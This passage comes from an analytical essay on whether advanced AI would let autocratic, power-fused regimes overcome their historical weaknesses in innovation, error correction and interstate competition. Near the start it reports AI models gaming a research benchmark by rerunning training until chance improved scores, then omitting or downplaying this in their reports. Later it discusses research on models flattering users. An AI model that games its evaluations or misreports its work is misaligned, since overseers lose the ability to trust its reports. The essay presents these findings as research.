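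Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a stricter test by Epoch AI, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on graphics chips to invent a better way to train language models. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human one that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. A more generous count gives Sol 35 percent, but its method made training much slower.

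Both models exaggerated their success. They repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, which Fable 5 described as done "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A minister relying on such reports would have much the same problem as a Soviet planner relying on reports from factory managers.

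This task did have a measurable score, so the lack of a check can't fully explain the difference from mathematics. But every trial required an expensive training run and chance affected the result, whereas a proof checker costs little to run and nobody passes it by luck.

Newer models did better than Sol and Fable 5, but Owen and Bye report that they still fell short of the human method, even though they had probably read about it. In late November, the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* noted that AI systems were proposing and testing their own ideas in some projects, while people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

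These limits may not last. Skilled forecasters had given only a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026. Williams thinks the ability behind the proof of that hypothesis might speed up AI research, or might not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

In some fields, ideas from a better AI model would still need time-consuming tests in the real world. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug against a lung disease. Researchers then had to give the drug or a placebo to 71 patients in China for twelve weeks. They published the results in 2025, with larger trials still to come. One-party rule does not prevent a trial like this. A new consumer product is harder to test under such a regime, because someone must be free to sell it and customers must be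 free to refuse it.

Other ideas need critics who can speak in public. In 1948 the Soviet authorities, with Stalin's support, banned the teaching of genetics in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who believed that crops could pass on characteristics they acquired from their surroundings. Biologists abroad already had good evidence that he was wrong, and Soviet experiments could have refuted him. An AI could have designed those experiments quickly, but they would still have needed permission from the institutes that Lysenko and his allies ran.

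### Could one regime run its own competition?

A ruler who can't tolerate ten thousand independent scientists might be willing to run ten thousand AI ones. He could tell each to start from a different assumption and reward them for disagreeing, and none of them could emigrate or publish independently. If the AI researchers did try different things, he could test many ideas without sharing any power.

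The early evidence is discouraging. In 2024, Chenglei Si and two colleagues at Stanford had a language model produce 4,000 research ideas on a single topic. After they removed near-duplicates, about 200 remained. If each distinct idea had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a breakthrough, 200 ideas would give an 18 percent chance of at least one breakthrough, compared with 98 percent for 4,000 distinct ideas.

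Expert reviewers rated the best of the AI ideas more novel than ideas by human researchers, with an average of 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84. In a later study, 43 researchers carried out ideas of both kinds, and reviewers who saw the results no longer rated the AI ideas higher.

Using several models helps less than one might hope. For the 2025 paper *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 models 50 times to write a metaphor about time. The answers formed two main groups, in which time was either a river or a weaver. Across a hundred open-ended requests, the average similarity in meaning between two models' answers ranged from 71 to 82 percent, depending on the pair. China's DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 81 percent, although companies in rival countries built them.

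Models also make similar mistakes on questions of fact. In another 2025 study, Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If each question had four options, models choosing at random among the wrong ones would agree a third of the time. People's mistakes would coincide too, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the most accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so asking a second model is a weaker check than it seems.

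AI also seems to narrow what human scientists study. In the largest study of this, published in *Nature* in 2026, Qianyue Hao and colleagues trained a program to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a 4.63 percent smaller range of topics and involved 22 percent less engagement between scientists working on related papers.

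The narrowing is small, and the study can't prove that AI caused it. Most of the papers used older kinds of machine learning, not language models. Hao and colleagues think that AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data. This would be a particular problem for a regime that wanted its AI to explore neglected questions, which usually have the least data.

A regime could reduce the sameness of a model's answers. Researchers found in 2025 that asking a model for several answers, with a probability for each, made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one answer at a time. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose changes to computer programs, tests them automatically and builds on the ones that score well. Where a reliable test exists, a government could therefore get a good deal of variety from one model by running it many times and discarding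 the failures.

Where no such test exists, somebody has to decide which of the ten thousand AI researchers to believe. If one committee decides, it can still reject the best idea everywhere at once, as the Ming court could, no matter how many proposals the researchers produce.

AI could also narrow the gap between fused and divided societies by making the divided ones less varied, without making the fused ones more inventive. If ten governments consult the same model about which projects to support, they will tend to reject the same ones. If they all decide alike, a project has no more chance of finding support than it would under a single government.

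### Advice that pleases the ruler

Correcting a mistake requires someone to notice it, the ruler to accept that it is a mistake, and the government to change course. AI could help greatly with noticing mistakes. It has no career to protect, so its reports might include what ministers are afraid to tell the ruler.

In practice, models often tell people what they want to hear. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did when answering similar requests for advice, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up after a quarrel. They also rated the flattering answers higher and trusted the model more.

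That last result helps explain the flattery. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and researchers at Anthropic found in 2023 that raters sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that users publicly mocked it, and the company withdrew it within days.

A ruler's private AI adviser would get no such public correction. The person who needed to complain would be the ruler, who was enjoying the flattery, and the engineers would know that his ratings mattered. They might not have to train the model to please him, because he could replace any version that annoyed him.

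AI models don't have to flatter, though. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues rejected every draft they were given, so models can be harsh when set up to be. A ruler who wanted honest criticism could have a model argue against each of his plans, and he would probably get better objections than a frightened cabinet would give him. But AI can't make a ruler want to hear objections or be willing to act on them.

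### Why a ruler might block a useful invention

A ruler may understand that a change would make his country richer and still refuse it. Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson explained why in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006). Many people lose money from new technology, as hand weavers did from power looms, but they usually can't stop it. Acemoglu and Robinson focus more on political losers, people who hold power and might lose it because of the change, and so have both a motive to block it and the means.

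As a simplified example, suppose a ruler collects 20 in taxes and values power itself, with its safety and status, at another 80, for a total of 100. He has a 95 percent chance of staying in power, so his position is worth 95 to him. A new technology would raise his taxes to 26 and the total to 106, but it would also enrich a new class of factory owners who might overthrow him. He gains only if his chance of staying in power remains above about 90 percent (95 ÷ 106). If he expects it to fall to 85 percent, he will block the technology, even though it would make the country 30 percent richer.

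If he cared only about taxes, he would accept any chance above 73 percent. The more a ruler has to lose along with his office, the more often he will turn down useful inventions. This is a particular danger in a fused regime, where someone who loses political power is likely to lose everything else too.

Acemoglu and Robinson's main examples are Austria and Russia in the early nineteenth century. Francis I of Austria reportedly rejected a proposal for a steam railway because it might bring revolution into the country. Before 1842 Russia had only one railway, a short line from St Petersburg to the tsar's palaces.

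In their model, rulers are most likely to block innovation when they face little competition but a new technology could still bring them down. Politicians who face strong competition tend not to block innovation, because they could lose office anyway and a better economy may help them stay in power. Rulers who are completely secure also have little reason to block it.

### Inventions without inventors

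AI might remove much of this motive. In the past, a ruler who wanted new industries had to tolerate inventors, investors and factory owners, who could become rivals. If the state's own AI made the discoveries and state factories used them, there would be no new class to fear. In the example, the ruler's chance of survival would stay at 95 percent and his position would be worth about 101 instead of 95, so he would gain by allowing the technology.

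AI could also make a ruler more secure in general. Chinese police already use facial recognition to prevent unrest. A ruler protected this way might become one of Acemoglu and Robinson's secure rulers, who can let the economy change without much risk of losing power.

This reply is probably right about many technologies. A better battery or a new antibiotic does little to help people organize against the government. If a state laboratory could invent such things without independent scientists, the ruler would have no good reason to refuse them.

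But a ruler may fear the people who use an invention more than the people who invented it. Francis I seems to have worried about what the trains would carry. A locomotive designed by a state AI would still have brought strangers and newspapers to Vienna. The same problem arises with anything that makes it easier for people to meet, talk or move money, so a ruler with the best AI inventor in the world might still suppress some of its best inventions.

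The ruler's own subordinates can also lose power when a new technology is adopted. In the 1960s the Soviet computer scientist Viktor Glushkov designed OGAS, a national network that would have collected economic data from factories and helped the planners in Moscow. It involved no private firms and would have strengthened the centre. According to the historian Benjamin Peters, the finance minister opposed it because it would have shifted power to a rival agency. In 1970 the Politburo approved only a much weaker version, and the ministries went on building separate systems that often couldn't work together. An AI that could replace whole ministries would give many more officials a reason to resist.

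A ruler who felt completely secure would have less reason to block new technology, but also less reason to correct his mistakes. Khrushchev continued to protect Lysenko after Stalin's death, despite repeated protests from Soviet scientists. Lysenko lost his position only after Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from office in October 1964, and Soviet universities could then teach genetics again. If AI had made it impossible to remove Khrushchev, Lysenko might have kept his position until Khrushchev died.

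## Would competition between states still punish fused power?

A ruler whom nobody at home can remove may still have foreign rivals, but they can exploit his mistakes only if they stay independent and have enough time to get ahead of him. AI could affect both conditions, and it could also change which kind of regime competes best.

### When does a lead keep growing?

Chu, Peretto and Furukawa (2023), in *Evolution from Political Fragmentation to a Unified Empire in a Malthusian Economy*, model farming states that compete for land. A state with more people wins more land, and the extra land feeds more people. For any two states,

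land ratio = ratio of military strength × (population ratio)^elasticity.

The elasticity measures how much a larger population helps a state win land. At 0.5, a 1 percent rise in the population ratio raises the land ratio by about half a percent.

Suppose two states have equally good soldiers and farmers, but one has four times as many people. At an elasticity of 0.5, the larger state can hold twice as much land as its rival. Land limits how many people each state can feed, so its population lead also falls to 2 to 1. It can then hold 1.4 times as much land, and the lead keeps shrinking. At an elasticity of 1.5, the 4 to 1 lead instead grows to 8 to 1 and then to about 23 to 1. In the full model, populations adjust more gradually.

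Chu and colleagues prove that every state survives if the elasticity is below 1. If it is exactly 1, the state with the best combination of army, farming and restrained taxation eventually takes everything. They leave higher values to future work, so the example with 1.5 goes beyond their results.

The elasticity also affects whether rivals can punish bad government. Suppose the larger state is so badly run that each new population ratio is only 60 percent of what it would otherwise be:

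| Elasticity | Starting ratio | After one round | After two | After three | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 9.5 | No limit |

At 0.5 the badly run state shrinks to about a third of its rival's size but survives, and at 1 it disappears. At 1.5 it wins, because its head start outweighs its bad government. A fused regime with a large enough early lead could therefore suffer a heavy innovation penalty and still defeat all its rivals.

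A state can survive but be tiny compared with its rival if the elasticity is only just below 1. A state whose army is twice as effective as its rival's ends up with 4 times the rival's population at an elasticity of 0.5, but 1,024 times at 0.9. The most productive country also may not have the best army. Chu and colleagues show that a state can win through military strength alone, and that its empire may support fewer people than the states it replaced.

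Europe before the French Revolution seems to have had a low elasticity. *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016) uses data on all of Europe's states between 1100 and 1790 and finds that small states were more likely to survive than large ones. Rich cities could hire soldiers instead of conscripting their own people. In the fifteenth century, Venice's revenue was 60 percent greater than France's.

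### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

With advanced AI, economic growth may matter more than land. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, asks whether the leading country in AI could come to dominate the others without fighting them. Forethought imagines AI and robots that can do all human work. A country could then use its output to build more of them, which would produce more output, so larger economies would grow faster.

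Suppose an economy's annual growth rate is 2 percent multiplied by its size. An economy of size 4 starts by growing at 8 percent, and one of size 1 at 2 percent. The larger economy is 4 times the size of the smaller one at the start, 16 times after ten years and 76 times after twelve. This resembles an elasticity above 1. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth so dramatically.

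Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the others. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all the other countries traded freely with each other, their combined economy would be three times as large and would grow faster. The leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow them. Forethought estimates that the United States might reach about 70 percent if AI helped it as much as the Industrial Revolution helped Britain. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

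No country can make everything it needs. Without foreign suppliers, American chipmakers would have to rediscover what engineers at ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, already know. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output by two-thirds. A leader that produced more than half of world output would still do so afterwards, and could recover quickly if its economy was doubling every year. But the losses might well be unequal, because a country that lacked one essential machine could suffer much more than the country that made it.

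Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, the announcement alone made similar systems easier to build. AI would also need factories, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI might instruct German workers in a German factory, and the new robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales abroad.

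In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably do this, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. A commenter on the LessWrong version thinks secrecy would get easier because, if AI systems did all the sensitive research, no human employees would know any secrets to leak.

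A fused regime might be better at this kind of secrecy than an open society, where companies would lobby and sue to keep their foreign customers. Forethought suggests that a small group might attempt it after seizing power in a coup. In that case, fused power would itself be an advantage in the race.

### Inventing and adopting

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country rises by spreading a widely useful technology through its whole economy, and he doubts that the first inventor usually gains the most. Germany led in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine-building methods through many American industries, which had plenty of ordinary engineers to apply them.

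If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months in building the best model would matter little, because other countries would have years to catch up while hospitals, factories and offices learned to use AI. A fused regime might struggle to spread AI if local managers avoided new methods, as Soviet factory directors did. But it might also be able to order every ministry and state factory to adopt a proven system.

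Ding's evidence comes from technologies that people had to learn to use. An AI that could redesign a factory and train its staff might spread much faster than electricity did. A delay would then also leave a country further behind. If a country is four months behind a leader whose economy grows by 10 percent a year, its output is about 3 percent lower than the leader's. If output doubled every month, the same delay would leave the leader producing 16 times as much.

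So far, leads in AI seem to shrink. Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of American ones despite having fewer advanced chips. This is evidence about how well companies can copy models, not about economies run by AI, which don't exist yet. The pattern could also change if the leading companies stopped selling access to their best models.

Rivalry seems to make countries adopt technology faster. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that over the past two hundred years, countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. Governments encouraged new technology because they feared attack or coercion. A country that outgrew all its rivals would lose this reason to keep improving, much as China's emperors did.

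### What nuclear weapons protect

Forethought leaves military action out of its analysis, but a country that was falling behind might not accept its decline peacefully. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), states guard their relative power because they can't count on anyone else for protection. A government that expected to be powerless within a few years could sabotage the leading country's data centres while it still could. If that government had nuclear weapons, invading in retaliation would be very dangerous. Other nuclear powers might therefore be able to demand a share of the technology.

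Nuclear weapons also protect badly run regimes. In Chu and colleagues' terms, they make land respond very little to size. By South Korean estimates, income per head is roughly thirty times as high in the South as in the North, yet the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. It first relied on Chinese and Soviet support, and since 2006 it has also had nuclear weapons.

Nuclear weapons can prevent conquest, but a regime's own officials can still compare it with other countries. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads, yet it collapsed in 1991 without an invasion. Its leaders had begun reforms in the 1980s partly because they could see their economy falling behind.

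AI might weaken this protection by helping a country find enemy submarines or shoot down missiles. An economic lead could then help a country take territory again, as it helped Europe's empires. If the protection holds, more regimes will survive, including the worst ones.

### Why rulers bargained with their subjects

Hoffman's tournament can improve weapons even when rulers share no power at home. But some historians think war also forced European rulers to share power. Tilly (1985) argues in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* that rulers needed men, food and money from their subjects to defeat their rivals. When ordinary people resisted strongly enough, rulers gave them legal rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies. These concessions limited what later rulers could do.

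Suppose a king could take 60 in taxes by force, but would spend 25 on soldiers and collectors, leaving him 35. An assembly offers him 50, and will collect it for 5, in return for the right to refuse future taxes. This leaves him 45, so he accepts. If machines could collect the 60 by force for 5, he would keep 55 and have no reason to call an assembly.

Some twentieth-century rulers avoided such bargains without AI. Tilly, a sociologist, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union supplied many newer states with weapons and military training. Rulers of these newer states had less need to bargain with taxpayers, and their armies grew much stronger than any other organization in their countries.

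Tilly admits that his essay offers "no evidence worthy of the name", and the link between war and shared power has clear exceptions. The king of Qin needed huge numbers of peasants as soldiers and taxpayers but gave them no parliament. To win a share of power, people also had to be organized well enough to refuse a ruler's demands. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* argues that rulers try to get as much revenue as they can whether or not they face foreign threats, because they always have rivals at home. If so, war may have influenced these bargains less than Tilly thought.

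### What if rulers no longer need them?

If AI replaced most workers and soldiers, a ruler could fight a war while asking little of his people. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop this argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. They compare AI with oil. A government that lives on oil revenue gains little from educating its people, since it doesn't depend on taxing what they earn. Drago and Laine expect governments to depend similarly on taxes from companies that own or use AI. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied only 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

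Oil has not had the same effect everywhere. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had a little over $8,000 a year in resource revenue per head between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that oil-rich autocrats built welfare states when they faced a credible threat of revolt. But a ruler with AI surveillance and armed drones might not fear revolt.

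Soldiers can also restrain a ruler by disobeying, which robots under the ruler's control would not do. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempted coup in Moscow soon collapsed.

Competition between states could make this worse. *The Intelligence Curse* draws on a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that states can't freely choose how to organize themselves because they must keep up with rivals. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could have the best weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of infantry. Power then became less concentrated, and economic inequality fell.

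AI could reverse the advantage of open societies. Suppose an open country produces 100 and spends 30 on schools, health care and pensions, leaving 70 for competing with other states. A fused regime spends only 5 on its people. While the economy depends on skilled workers, this neglect reduces the regime's output to 60, leaving 55. Once AI does the work, neglect reduces output much less. Even if weaker innovation limits the regime's output to 90, it has 85 left, and the open country would be ahead only if the regime's output fell below 75.

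The open country could still win if the penalty kept growing. If the fused regime fell a further 1 percent behind each year, it would lose its advantage in about 18 years. But it might use that advantage to conquer or outgrow the open country before then.

This argument assumes that AI income is as dependable as oil income, which is doubtful. An oil field stays valuable for decades, but a rival can make an AI model obsolete within months. A government that relied on one national AI company could soon lose its revenue, so it would still need people or machines to produce new ideas.

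It is also unclear whether AI is more like bronze or iron. Few organizations can afford the largest data centres, but anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloadable model, and small drones are cheap enough for rebels and minor states. AI's effect on power will probably depend on whether groups with cheap systems can resist those with the most expensive ones. Even iron weapons didn't guarantee freedom, since Rome's emperors also equipped large armies with them.

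People can keep political influence without working, too. Retired people in democracies do little paid work, but they vote and receive pensions. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine accept Norway as a success but doubt many countries could copy it. They think economic incentives eventually reshape political institutions, and that democracy spread partly because industrial states needed educated, productive citizens. If they are right, voting rights might survive for a generation or two and then weaken. Norway has resisted such incentives for half a century, but it has needed its workers throughout that time.

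### If no freer country were left

In extracts on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or only by luck. Hitler lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan concludes that a totalitarian regime lasts only if it can keep producing leaders who believe in it.

Freer rivals make this difficult. To keep up with them, the regime has to let promising officials learn about the outside world, and some of them lose faith in the system. Alexander Yakovlev, for example, studied at Columbia University in the late 1950s and later spent ten years as the Soviet ambassador to Canada. In the 1980s he became one of the main architects of Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms.

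A totalitarian world government would have no freer countries to keep up with, and none that could tempt its officials or take in citizens who fled. Its citizens might not know that life could be better. Caplan therefore sees movement towards world government as the great political danger, and anything that solves the problem of succession as the great technological danger. Writing on Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 percent probability to a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand, though he admitted that this involved guesswork.

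AI could help a regime with succession by checking every candidate's private messages for signs of doubt. It could also keep enforcing a dead founder's instructions. If AI systems could learn from foreign research on their own, fewer officials would need to study abroad, so the regime might avoid Caplan's dilemma even while freer rivals existed.

China's history fits part of his argument. Its dynasties fell to rebels and invaders even when they had no freer neighbour, so the absence of rivals didn't make any of them permanent. But the new rulers usually restored a similar system. Chu and colleagues' model leaves out such collapses, so its single surviving empire never breaks up. A real one might, which would at least create rivals again.

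Caplan also warns that people who want a world government to deal with global catastrophes may be helping to bring about a worse catastrophe. This objection is much weaker against treaties, because countries could agree to limits on dangerous AI and inspect each other's data centres while remaining independent. A world federation with strong member states would not be totalitarian either, though its citizens would have nowhere else to go if it became so.

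### Is power concentrating inside open societies?

Comparison with open societies abroad restrains a fused regime only while those societies remain different from it. Some critics think AI is reducing that difference. Zuckerman, in *AI's railroad to corruption*, warns that giving so much power to the few companies with the largest AI data centres could bring back the corruption of the Gilded Age, when railway owners bought political influence in late nineteenth-century America. Higdon (2026), in *Big Tech and Democracy*, argues that corporate monopolies and their partnerships with government are escaping public oversight.

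Higdon sees private control of AI as a threat to democracy. But government control would bring political and economic power closer together, and AI now matters to armies and public opinion as well. An open society that tries to solve the problem of private monopoly could therefore move towards fused power.

American politicians and company leaders have already discussed giving the government part-ownership of AI companies. President Trump told reporters in June 2026 that he was open to it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a 5 percent stake in each leading company, according to a Financial Times report (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). Anthropic had not discussed such a stake with the White House by early July, according to PYMNTS (2026, *Anthropic,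 White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*).

A stake of 5 percent wouldn't give the government control. Norway's government owns about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, and Norway is still one of the freest countries. The greater risk is that a government that profits from a few companies and buys from them will be reluctant to regulate them or break them up.

Competition between these companies is still strong in some respects. Several of them sell advanced models, and a customer can switch to a downloadable one that is only months behind. Power is more concentrated among their suppliers. ASML is the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, so a newcomer with a better idea for a model depends on very few hardware suppliers.

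A company might try to turn a lead in AI into power over everyone else. Forethought considers how one could outgrow the world after gaining a monopoly on the best AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, such as machines and buildings. A company that started with $1 trillion would have $512 trillion after nine months if its capital doubled every month. Forethought thinks this is unlikely, partly because governments would have strong reasons to intervene.

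An alliance between a company and its government may be more dangerous than a company acting alone. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers want. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8 percent, mainly because their own governments could notice and stop them.

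These numbers are largely personal guesses, as nonplus says. But such an alliance would remove the check that made the company's own attempt unlikely to succeed.

Even partial concentration of power inside open societies could help fused regimes. Suppose a fused regime produces 80 and its open rival produces 100. If monopolies and political favours cut the rival's output to 85, the regime would be only about 6 percent behind instead of 20, without having improved. Its officials would also find less to envy when they went abroad.
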